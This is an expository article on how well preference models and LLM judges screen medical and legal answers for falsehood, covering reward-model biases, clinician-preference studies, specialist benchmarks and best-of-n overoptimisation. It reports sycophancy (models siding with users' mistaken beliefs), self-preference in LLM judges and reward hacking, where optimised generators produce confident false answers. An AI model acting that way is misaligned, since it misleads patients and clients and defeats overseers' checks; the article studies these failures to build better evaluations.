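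The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature raised an answer's chance of winning by more than about six points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. The users were the crowdworkers who labelled the answers, so they were favouring answers that matched their own views. Truthful answers also won more often, other things being equal.

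Several small advantages can together outweigh truthfulness. In a logistic model, an answer with a 56% chance of being preferred scores 0.24 higher than its rival. If truthfulness is worth that much and a false answer has three other advantages of the same size, the false answer leads by 0.48 and wins 62% of the time.

Truthfulness may matter more to crowdworkers than the regression suggests, because GPT-4 judged the answers' truthfulness and any errors it missed would weaken the measured link between truthfulness and crowdworkers' choices.

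Sharma and colleagues then tested people and a preference model on 266 common misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for comment. A language model wrote one persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. The researchers also wrote denials with no explanation, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me."

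The preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored sycophantic answers, which agreed with a user's misconception, above bare denials 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model rewards agreement, because the denials were also short, hesitant and unexplained. Corrections with explanations are a fairer comparison, and they usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers. But on the hardest eighth of the misconceptions, the sycophantic answers scored higher 45% of the time.

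Five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, compared each sycophantic answer with the explained correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The labellers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so the result shows how well they could resist a persuasive false argument. Lay labellers in an expert domain are in a similar position.

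The comparison favoured the false answers because Sharma and colleagues used another preference model to choose the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each one. They describe no such selection for the corrections. They also warn that some of the supposed misconceptions may be true. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often sycophantic answers are preferred in ordinary data.

The researchers also added an explicit request for factual accuracy to the start of the conversation before the preference model scored it. Using these scores to pick the best of many sycophantic attempts produced truthful answers more often than using the ordinary scores. The preference model evidently contained some information about the facts that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

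### The same biases in current preference models

Developers have since tried to remove some of these biases from their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the biases that remain in five openly available reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older DeBERTa-based model from 2023.

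Researchers measured the penalty for hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers to questions with known answers. To test the effect of length, they had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. To test the effect of agreeing with the user, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward model got right without it.

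| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Right solution beats wrong one, normal length | Right solution beats wrong one, padded | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 9 points | 50% | 84% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 31 points | 79% | 68% | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23 points | 85% | 71% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 23 points | 81% | 56% | 58% |
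| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27 points | 75% | 68% | 31% |

Hedging reduced accuracy most in the four newer models. DeBERTa's accuracy fell less, but it was already close to chance on these questions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects including medicine and law, the leading model (Skywork-Llama-8B) scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 46% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the direct one higher 98% of the time.

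A screen that flags low scores would therefore tend to send hedged but correct answers to the experts while letting confident false ones through. But the test used one stock phrase, and a hedge that carries information, such as a note that few trials included children, might have a different effect.

The length results show that removing a bias can create the opposite one. Padding helped the right solution under DeBERTa but hurt it under all four newer models. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers. On RewardBench 2, however, the newer models' scores still tended to rise with length, perhaps because many of the longer answers there were better.

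The figures for agreement are more troubling, because all of these models scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. A patient who writes "I think I should double the dose" could raise the score of an answer that recommends doubling it.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines superficial cues such as paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, as well as length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists invented supporting details among the documented biases. This bias is especially relevant to medicine and law, where a made-up trial or precedent makes an answer look complete and a lay labeller is unlikely to check that it exists.

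Some of these biases may come from AI labels, since Skywork used both people and AI systems to curate its training data.

Some of the biases can be reduced without retraining. Fein and colleagues recorded the network's internal activations just before the final layer, which turns them into a score. They averaged the activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that component from the activations h for each new answer:

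h′ = h − (p · h) p

This brought the average hedging penalty for every model to within four points of zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The corrected scores also distinguished useful hedges from needless ones. They were usually higher for the direct version on questions where the model had ranked the answers correctly, and higher for the hedged version where it had ranked them incorrectly. The networks therefore contained information about which questions they were likely to get wrong, but a general penalty on hedging had mostly hidden it in the original scores.

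The same method failed for agreement with the user. On MMLU, it cut the rate at which the AllenAI model sided with mistaken users from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also cut the rate at which the model sided with correct users from 83% to 37%. Agreement is sometimes a good sign, and a simple subtraction can't separate those cases from the rest.

Correcting for one cue may also shift weight to others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for length alone can redirect training pressure towards sycophancy or expressed confidence. It also cites earlier length corrections that lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Anyone using a preference model to screen for untruthful answers should therefore correct for length first, then measure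 again how much confidence and agreement affect its scores.

### When the labellers are clinicians

Expert labellers can check more, so they should need these cues less. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined whether this is enough to make preference a good guide to clinical safety. They used data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate language models' medical answers. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons without knowing which model wrote each answer.

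The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness. A rating of −1 or −2 counts as a clinically meaningful failure. Each clinician's choice can therefore be compared with their own ratings of both answers. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that even expert preference is a poor proxy for safety.

Part of the evidence comes from rankings of whole models. GPT-OSS 120B ranked first by preference but failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second and failed in 7.2%, while Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to last and failed in only 6.8%.

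The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the correlation across the twelve models in its results table is about −0.06. (The paper reports covering 13 models.) A correlation near zero would still fit the claim that preference doesn't track safety.

However, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge, the models answered different mixes of cases. Each comparison is between two answers to the same case, so a hard case is hard for both models, but a model's failure rate goes up when it gets harder cases. Suppose one model answers difficult cases and fails on 40% of them while its opponents fail on 60%. Another answers easy cases and fails on 5% while its opponents fail on 2%. Clinicians who always chose the safer answer would rank the first model higher, despite its far higher failure rate. The model rankings therefore can't show that clinicians chose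 unsafe answers.

The ratings of individual pairs are better evidence. Elhassan and colleagues analysed 5,168 comparisons with complete data, though not every clinician rated every criterion. The first column below shows how often the clinician rated the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, and the last column shows how often they rated it lower.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Equal | Chosen answer rated lower |
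|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Uncertainty management | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

When a clinician rated one answer as more accurate than the other, they chose it 97% of the time. The paper emphasises that the chosen answer was no more accurate in 39.0% of comparisons, and says that such votes carry no positive safety signal. But in nearly all of these comparisons the clinician had rated the two answers equally accurate, so they had to choose on some other ground, and choosing the clearer answer is not a sign of poor judgement.

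The 97% is probably too high, though, because the same person made both judgements. A clinician who liked an answer may have rated its accuracy generously, much as the crowdworkers marked irrelevant texts as less factual. Clinicians also agreed with one another less about accuracy than about harmlessness. A second clinician's accuracy ratings would probably have matched the first one's choices less often.

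Elhassan and colleagues also asked what best explains the choices. They fitted logistic regressions to different groups of features and compared them by McFadden's pseudo-R squared:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood of a coin toss)

A value of 0 means the regression predicts no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The last column below converts each value into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the regression gave to the clinician's actual choice.

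| Features used | Pseudo-R² | Probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or referring the user elsewhere | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness ("surface" features) | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper concludes that surface features outweigh safety, but the gap is small. The surface group also has a slight advantage in fitting the data because it has three features, while the safety group has two.

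A bigger problem is that completeness doesn't belong in the "surface" group. An answer about a new prescription that leaves out a dangerous interaction is misleading as well as incomplete. The clinicians rated completeness and clarity themselves, so the group measures much more than presentation. A regression on length alone would have better tested whether clinicians reward appearances.

The two groups also overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18, and adding accuracy and harmlessness to the surface features raises it by 0.14. Each group therefore adds information about the choice that the other lacks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians chose mainly on appearance.

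There is some evidence that length matters to experts too. Clinicians tended to choose longer answers, but they rated about half of the long answers as inaccurate, compared with 24% of the short ones. This doesn't show that padding misled them, because hard cases may produce longer answers. Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.62), but among long ones the correlation was 0.01. This may be because long answers are harder to check, but the evidence is only suggestive with so few models.

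Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a vote whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness. In the 5,168 comparisons, this would change at most about 6% of votes and none of the ties.

The title's claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety is therefore too strong for individual choices between answers. A clinician's preference provides a lot of information about which answer that clinician considers more accurate. But it doesn't measure accuracy, because more than a third of the choices were between answers with equal accuracy ratings, and a choice records only which of the two answers the clinician preferred.

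The electrocardiogram cases show why the second limitation matters for a screen. Clinicians rated 86.9% of the answers to these cases as inaccurate. If each answer appears in the same number of pairs, both answers are inaccurate in at least 74% of pairs, but every comparison still produces a winner. A preference model trained on those winners would learn which inaccurate answers clinicians disliked less. A screen needs to flag both answers, and only the separate accuracy ratings record that both are inaccurate.

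## Testing a preference model on specialist material

A preference model's score on a general benchmark can mislead a developer who wants to screen medical or legal answers, but it is usually the only score available. Skywork-Llama-8B led the general benchmark RewardBench 2 when Fein and colleagues examined its biases. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it and Skywork-Qwen-8B, which ranked lower on RewardBench 2, on pairs of answers about Chinese law. Skywork-Llama-8B picked the better answer 71% of the time, and Skywork-Qwen-8B did so 78% of the time.

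The alternative is to test the preference model on the specialist material itself and compare its scores with expert verdicts. Every stage has a cheaper substitute, but each substitute leaves some kind of failure undetected.

### Building the test

The answers should come from the language model that the screen will check, using the kind of question it will receive in practice. Language models tend to make particular kinds of error that a ready-made test is unlikely to contain. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, asked doctors to review a model built to support decisions about hospital patients. In 14 cases, one doctor found an error that someone writing a test would be unlikely to invent: the model had described a 45-year-old man with a heart attack when the records concerned women aged 70 or 74.

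Next, at least two qualified people should read each answer, without seeing the preference model's score, and mark any false or misleading claim. They need a "cannot tell" option and enough time to look things up. Asking them only which of two answers they prefer takes less effort, but the results are much less stable. In the CLR-voyance study, two family doctors comparing pairs of answers gave the same verdict only 47% of the time (kappa 0.05). When the same doctors judged whether an answer met specific criteria, their kappa was 0.66.

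The time experts spend on each case matters as much as the wording of the question. Two orthopaedic surgeons in that study took a median of 13 and 18 seconds per case to choose between answers, although the CLR-voyance model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters and would take several minutes to read. A hurried expert relies on the same cues as a lay labeller, so qualifications alone don't ensure an expert judgement.

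The developer then pairs each true answer with a false one that otherwise looks similar. If the true answer is longer in 70% of pairs, a rule that always picks the longer answer will score 70% without any knowledge of medicine. Making the true answer longer in exactly half the pairs lowers that score to 50%. The same precaution applies to confidence and formatting, and also to authorship, because a model can succeed by recognising who wrote each answer.

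An expert can create well-matched pairs by taking false answers from the generator and correcting only the false claim in each. This keeps the generator's style and its real mistakes. The correction may leave a trace, such as a more precise sentence in a vague paragraph, so the expert should also make a harmless edit to the false version. Some pairs of unedited answers are still worth including, because real answers often differ in several ways at once.

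Answers that can't be paired should stay in the test. If every answer to a question is false, there is no true answer to pair them with, so the question doesn't count toward pairwise accuracy. A test limited to pairs would therefore leave out many questions like the electrocardiogram cases in the study by Elhassan and colleagues, where a screen is most needed.

A scoring preference model evaluates each answer separately, and the developer should record the scores as well as which answer scored higher. Generative preference models and LLM judges usually compare both answers together, so the developer must test each pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% if the true answer always came first.

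Finally, the results should be separated by field and by type of error, because overall accuracy can hide poor performance in one category. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pairs with a wrong number but only 50% of pairs with a missing warning, which is no better than chance. If nine tenths of the test pairs involve wrong numbers and the rest involve missing warnings, its overall accuracy is still 86%.

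Breaking down the results requires more pairs than an overall figure. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, the approximate 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 78% has a margin of about 2 points with 1,331 pairs, 7 points with 124 and 11 points with 50.

### Pairs of legal answers

LegalRewardBench follows much of this procedure but differs in important ways. Huang and colleagues collected questions from Chinese law exams, an existing benchmark and their own legal material, each with a reference answer. The 41 kinds of task fall into five groups: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (such as building a timeline of a case), analysis, decisions (such as predicting a prison sentence) and drafting legal documents. About 30 language models supplied the answers, and people with legal training wrote marking schemes.

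The researchers used simple rules to score the answers in 182 of the final pairs. A predicted prison sentence, for example, started at 100 points and lost one for each month of error. For all other tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers against the marking scheme. The researchers then paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%, if the better one was in the top half.

One of five master's students in law checked each pair, and the researchers kept it only if the student agreed with the automatic ranking. The checking took 560 hours and left 1,331 pairs. (Franzone and colleagues built a different legal benchmark, on which only LLM judges supplied the labels.)

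Keeping only pairs with a clear gap and human confirmation probably makes the test easier than real use, where many answers are nearly right or disputed by experts. This filtering also doesn't remove errors that Gemini and the students shared. If both treated the same invented precedent as real, the pair stayed in the benchmark with the wrong label.

In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, students agreed with one another 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. Agreement was 65% on analysis and 96% on drafting. The drafting figure may be too high because the students could see Gemini's reasons when they compared these long documents.

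The pairs measure the overall quality of legal answers, not only their truth. In one published example, a company fails to pay a fine of 70,000 yuan. The chosen answer gives the surcharge for late payment as 3% a day, up to the amount of the original fine. The rejected answer refers only to "a specified proportion", which is less useful but not false.

The better answer in a pair can also be wrong. If the correct prison sentence is 36 months, predictions of 48 and 60 months score 88 and 76, so they could form a valid pair even though both are off by at least a year. A preference model can rank this pair correctly, but a screen for untruthful answers should flag both predictions.

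Length is also a problem. The chosen answers were on average a third longer than the rejected ones, and nearly twice as long for decisions. Huang and colleagues don't report how well a rule that picks the longer answer would have done. The imbalance may even have worsened the newer preference models' results, since these models gave padded answers lower scores in tests by Fein and colleagues.

### Results in law

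The table separates the models trained on preferences from the LLM judges. All figures are pairwise accuracies.

| Model | All pairs | Knowledge | Understanding | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoring preference models** | | | | |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 70.6% | 72.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 70.9% | 68.3% | 64.9% | 63.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 68.9% | 60.5% | 67.1% | 64.5% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 62.6% | 58.8% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
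| **Generative preference models** | | | | |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | 78.3% | 78.4% | 73.5% | 75.8% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 66.7% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| **LLM judges** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.7% | 93.0% | 78.7% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 84.2% | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 86.9%. The best preference model scored 78.1%, and the other five scored between 63% and 71%. Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general-purpose models are currently the most robust choice for judging legal answers, and that preference models trained on general data transfer less well.

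The comparison mixes two differences, though. All the preference models in the test have at most 8 billion parameters, while the leading judges are much larger and presumably know more law. Comparing models of the same family and size gives a different picture:

| Underlying model | Prompted as an LLM judge | Trained on preferences by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 70.9% |
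| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2% | 71.4% |

Preference training helped with judging legal answers in all three cases, but the results suggest that a small preference model is a poor substitute for a frontier LLM judge on this material.

Training on legal data had mixed results. Huang and colleagues made about 39,000 legal pairs by having GPT-5.2 score answers against a reference. A scoring preference model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on these pairs reached 73.0%, below the 75.7% that Qwen3-8B reached with a prompt alone. A generative preference model trained on the same pairs reached 79.0%. With the older Qwen2.5-7B as a base, both kinds of training helped, and the scoring model did better than the generative one.

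Giving LLM judges the reference answer helped more. GPT-5.2 rose from 80.5% to 88.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 86.9% to 91.8%. On decisions, GPT-5.2 gained 15 points. Part of this gain arises because annotators wrote the benchmark's marking schemes from the reference answers. Nearly half the decision pairs concern prison sentences, where an LLM judge with the reference answer only has to see which prediction is closer to it. The experiment didn't include preference models that output scores, and a screen for untruthful outputs has no reference answer for a new question.

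Small differences near the top of the table are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the labels slightly more often than the law students agreed with one another. This could reflect greater legal knowledge than the students have, or some preferences in common with Gemini, whose scores determined most of the labels.

### Medical errors by type

The legal benchmark separates results by task but not by type of error. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by type of error for medicine. Language models planted errors of 14 types in step-by-step reasoning for 6,500 medical questions, and physicians then reviewed the errors. A verifier has to mark each step as correct or erroneous.

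The researchers also trained their own verifier on 13,740 chains of reasoning made the same way. It learned from labels on individual steps, so it isn't a preference model, but its results show which errors remain hard to find after direct training on the task.

| Planted error | Share of affected steps the verifier found |
|---|---|
| A changed number | 97.5% |
| Unjustified dismissal of alternatives | 96.8% |
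| A misleading distraction | 95.5% |
| A missing safety check | 68.8% |
| A false medical fact in place of a true one | 67.2% |
| A missing prerequisite step | 53.4% |

The verifier found nearly all the altered numbers but missed a third of the false medical facts. A preference model trained on lay rankings would probably do worse because its training is less direct than the verifier's, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test one. Missing steps are also hard to detect because the remaining text may be entirely true, so finding the gap requires knowledge of what should have been there.

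Wrong steps can also lead to the right answer. One chain of reasoning includes a made-up blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis, a type of ovarian tumour called an immature teratoma. A test that checks only final answers would count this chain as sound.

Zheng and colleagues also tested LLM judges, and the results show why detection rates should be reported with false-alarm rates. QwQ-32B found 86% of the erroneous steps but accepted only 16% of the correct ones, so a reviewer relying on it would have to read almost every step. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, accepted 96% of the correct steps but found only 10% of the errors. Among the stronger judges, Claude Opus 4.5 found 83% of the errors, GPT-5.4 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42%.

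The trained verifier found 81% of the erroneous steps in reasoning that experts had originally written, but only 69% in reasoning that language models had generated. The questions also came from different sources, which may explain some of the gap. The lower figure is more relevant because a screen will check generated text. All the errors were planted, so none of these rates measures how often verifiers catch a model's natural mistakes.

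### When expert consensus is a weak standard

The CLR-voyance study tested LLM judges on model-written answers with no planted errors. Two surgeons compared answers about spinal patients, and two family doctors compared answers about patients with obesity. In each pair, one answer came from the CLR-voyance model and the other from GPT-5 or one of two smaller models. Nagar and colleagues measured how often the judges agreed with the doctors, using only pairs on which both doctors had chosen the same answer. They call the judges "preference models", but these are general models that were given a prompt and not trained on the doctors' choices.

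| LLM judge | Spine, all pairs | Spine, GPT-5's answers only | Obesity, all pairs | Obesity, GPT-5's answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 78.4% | 40.9% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.9% | 9.1% | 85.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 9.1% | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 0.0% | 69.2% | 72.0% |

On the spinal cases, GPT-5 preferred its own answer every time, while both surgeons preferred the other one. Nagar and colleagues interpret this as self-preference, which other researchers have found in LLM judges. But Qwen3-32B, which comes from a different developer, also preferred GPT-5's answer about 90% of the time. Both models may have preferred GPT-5's answers because they were shorter, or the surgeons may have had an unusual preference for long ones.

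Good evidence supports the second explanation. When the surgeons agreed on a winner, they chose the longer answer 99% of the time. One surgeon wrote in feedback that a tool for doctors should be comprehensive because missing something is negligence. One family doctor wanted the answer first and fewer tests. These are reasonable views about style, but they make the surgeons' choices a poor standard of truth, especially since the surgeons chose so quickly.

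Keeping only the pairs on which doctors agreed also removes the hard cases. Of the 108 obesity pairs that included GPT-5, the two doctors agreed on a winner in 27 and disagreed in 69. The accuracies in the last column are therefore based on about a quarter of the pairs.

Judges agreed with doctors more closely when asked about specific content. When Qwen3-32B judged whether answers met individual criteria, its kappa with the doctors was 0.53 for accuracy and 0.24 for communication quality. The most useful part of CLR-voyance for someone building a test is therefore its separate accuracy judgements, not its overall preferences.

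### Choosing among several answers

Pairwise accuracy is based on comparing a better answer with a single worse one. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons with more than one worse answer. The better answers were counsellors' original replies from 118 courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, some real and some simulated. Language models wrote the worse answers, following instructions to include a subtle fault such as judging the client or not listening. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the original reply 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

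The preference models first compared the original reply with one flawed reply. In a second test, the original had to score higher than four flawed replies.

| Preference model | Against one flawed reply | Against four flawed replies |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 83.7% | 60.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73.1% | 45.6% |

Much of the fall comes from requiring the counsellor's reply to beat four rivals instead of one, though Zhou and colleagues take it as a sign that pairwise tests may overestimate how well preference models work in realistic settings. If a model had an independent 83.7% chance of scoring the counsellor's reply above each rival, it would score it above all four only 49% of the time (0.837⁴). Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Skywork-Qwen-8B did better than 49% because its errors clustered on the same questions. On some questions, it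 evidently gave the counsellor's reply such a low score that almost any rival could beat it.

AllenAI-Llama-8B did best of the three models on counselling and worst on law, so doing well in one specialist field doesn't show that a model is competent in another. PRMB measures the quality of counselling, not factual truth. Some preference models may also have detected the language models' style instead of the planted faults.

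RewardBench 2 uses a similar format for ordinary subjects. In its factuality part, a model must score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. The questions come from general chatbot users, and language models did much of the checking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a score of about 84% for Skywork-Llama-8B across all of RewardBench 2. The same model's 71% on legal pairs is weaker than a direct comparison with that score suggests, because guessing on a pair gives 50%.

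A model's rank on specialist pairs helps predict how well it chooses between answers. Huang and colleagues had ten models each pick the best of four legal answers, and the models ranked in almost the same order as on LegalRewardBench (a rank correlation of 0.98). But the gains were small. The average quality score was 51.0 without selection, 52.4 when Skywork-Qwen-8B picked the answer and 54.3 when Claude Opus 4.5 did. The experiment used only 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, one of which had also supplied some of LegalRewardBench's pairs.

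### Tests with certain answers

Disagreement between experts limits how far any medical or legal test can be trusted. Mathematical proofs written in Lean avoid this problem because the language lets a computer check every step. *FormalRewardBench*, by Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, contains 250 pairs of Lean proofs, each with one valid and one invalid proof.

The researchers, who have formal training in mathematics, designed five kinds of fault, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the faulty versions. Some contain a single wrong detail or a typical mistake. Others are long and look impressive but are invalid, use Python code where a Lean proof is required, or include comments that defend a false step. The last kind is the closest to a persuasive false answer in medicine or law, because the explanation sounds right but the content is wrong.

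Claude Opus 4.5 scored the valid proof higher in 70.1% of pairs when it graded each proof separately. When it compared the two directly, once in each order, it picked the valid proof both times in 59.8% of pairs. Random guessing would do this in 25% of pairs. Claude also wrote the faulty proofs, which may have unfairly helped or hurt its results.

The best of the generative judges trained on preferences, Con-J-Qwen2-7B, scored 52.8% with separate grades and 42.8% with direct comparison. Models trained specifically to write Lean proofs mostly did worse. Ulusan and colleagues attribute this to the difference between producing a proof and evaluating one. LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised in law, also showed no clear advantage as a judge on LegalRewardBench, where it scored 74.7%, about the same as the general-purpose Qwen3-8B.

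FormalRewardBench counts a tie as a failure when a model grades the proofs separately, so the lowest scores need careful interpretation. Skywork-Critic-8B scored 0% with separate grading but 22% in direct comparison. It probably gave both proofs the same grade, or no usable grade, instead of preferring the invalid proof every time. The benchmark doesn't include any scoring preference models.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a less formal version of the same idea in *JudgeBench*. They chose difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and took both the correct and the incorrect answer from the same language model, which removes most differences in style. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. Newer models do considerably better, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a score of 80% for Skywork-Llama-8B. A developer could copy this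 design for medical or legal questions with settled answers, but it would leave out most questions that depend on judgement.

### Known failures and how to find them

The failures below come from several kinds of model, so any one model may not have them all. A developer can test for each failure with a small set of specialist answers.

| Failure | Kind of model | Documented case | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
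| Marks down caution | Scoring preference model | Fein and colleagues found that hedging a right answer often made Skywork-Llama-8B prefer a wrong one | Add a hedge to true answers |
| Accepts the user's mistake | Scoring preference model | They found that AllenAI-Llama-8B often sided with users who were wrong | Add a wrong suggestion to the question |
| Can't judge long documents | Scoring preference model | InternLM2-1.8B-Reward scored 50% on legal drafting | Report results by task and length |
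| Ranks a sound answer below several flawed ones | Scoring preference model | Skywork-Qwen-8B fell from 84% to 61% on PRMB | Compare one sound answer with several flawed ones |
| Misses a false fact | Verifier trained on steps | Zheng and colleagues found that it missed 33% | Change one fact and nothing else |
| Misses an omission | Verifier trained on steps | It missed 47% of steps with a missing prerequisite | Delete a necessary step or warning |
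| Rejects sound content | LLM judge | QwQ-32B accepted only 16% of correct steps | Include plenty of sound answers |
| Favours one model's answers | LLM judge | GPT-5 always chose its own answer on the agreed spinal cases | Leave out the judge's own answers and compare |

Most of these tests are perturbation tests, which change one feature of a question or answer and measure the effect on the score. Some changes should make no difference, such as correcting a typo or turning a list into a paragraph. Others should lower the score, such as changing the maximum daily dose of paracetamol from 4 grams to 8 grams. If the wrong dose lowers the score by 0.2 but turning the list into a paragraph lowers it by 0.6, the preference model is more sensitive to layout than to a dangerous error.

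Changing only the answer also cancels the prompt offset, because both versions respond to the same question.

A perturbation can weaken a model's preference for a true answer without changing the model's accuracy. Suppose a true answer leads a false one by 1.5 points, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to an 82% probability that the true answer is preferred. Adding a polite introduction to the false answer cuts the lead to 0.3 points and the probability to 57%. The model still ranks the pair correctly, so its accuracy stays the same, but another small edit could reverse the order.

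*Reward Auditor* (2025) therefore looks at the model's confidence in the right answer across many pairs, before and after a perturbation. It asks whether confidence has fallen by more than chance would explain, and by how much. For each pair i, the change is

dᵢ = P(true answer wins, original) − P(true answer wins, perturbed)

A simple way to test whether the average change could be due to chance is to flip the sign of each dᵢ at random and recalculate the average, several thousand times. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, positive and negative changes would be equally likely, and the real average would be similar to the recalculated ones. If fewer than 5% of the recalculated averages are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

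Evaluators have to report the size of the effect separately, because with thousands of pairs even a harmless change of half a percentage point can pass this test. Testing many perturbations also produces false findings. If ten independent perturbations have no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will still pass the 5% threshold. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.5%, lowers that chance to about 5%.

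## Screening text from a generator trained to score well

Most of the tests described so far used answers that nobody had selected for their scores. In a hospital or law firm, however, the generator (the language model whose answers the screen checks) has usually gone through RLHF, so it has learned to produce high-scoring answers. Some developers also use best-of-n selection, in which they generate n answers to a question and keep the highest-scoring one.

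Both methods favour good answers as well as bad answers that the preference model overrates. If the overrated answers displace good ones, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

### When the highest scores are the least reliable

Suppose 80% of a generator's answers are true and 20% are false. The preference model's scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for true answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for false ones. A random true answer's score minus a random false answer's score then has mean 1 and standard deviation √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. This difference is positive 67% of the time, so the model's pairwise accuracy is 67%.

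About 0.135% of true answers and 2.28% of false ones score above 4. Because true answers are four times as common, high-scoring true answers make up 0.108% of all answers and high-scoring false ones make up 0.455%. About 81% of the answers scoring above 4 are therefore false.

This happens because scores vary more among false answers. In the last column below, both groups have a standard deviation of 1.58, which leaves the means and the pairwise accuracy unchanged.

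| Answers included | Share false, wider spread for false answers | Share false, equal spread |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 20% |
| Score above 0 | 13% | 15% |
| Score above 2 | 20% | 9% |
| Score above 3 | 42% | 7% |
| Score above 4 | 81% | 5% |

If scores for true and false answers are normally distributed with equal spreads, and true answers have the higher mean, a higher score always makes an answer more likely to be true. If the scores of false answers are more spread out, then beyond some point a higher score makes an answer less likely to be true, however far apart the means are. Pairwise accuracy can be the same in both cases, so measuring it doesn't reveal which one applies.

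A wider spread is plausible in an expert domain because a false answer can include whatever statistic or precedent makes it convincing, while a true answer can include only real ones. This is only an argument, so a developer should measure the spread on answers that experts have judged.

Best-of-n selection favours answers that score near the top of the table. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being false, choosing the better-scoring of two lowers the share of false answers to 14%. The share then rises to 27% when choosing from 16 answers, 58% from 100 and 95% from 1,000. If the scores of true and false answers are equally spread, the share falls at every step.

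When answers are not selected by score, a screen that flags every answer scoring below 0 would catch half of the false answers, along with 16% of the true ones. If the developer then uses the same preference model to pick the best of 100 answers, almost every selected answer scores above 2. The screen flags none of them, although 58% are false.

A model that only approves or rejects each answer has no extreme scores to chase. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the accuracy of best-of-n selection for this case. As n grows, accuracy approaches

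p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

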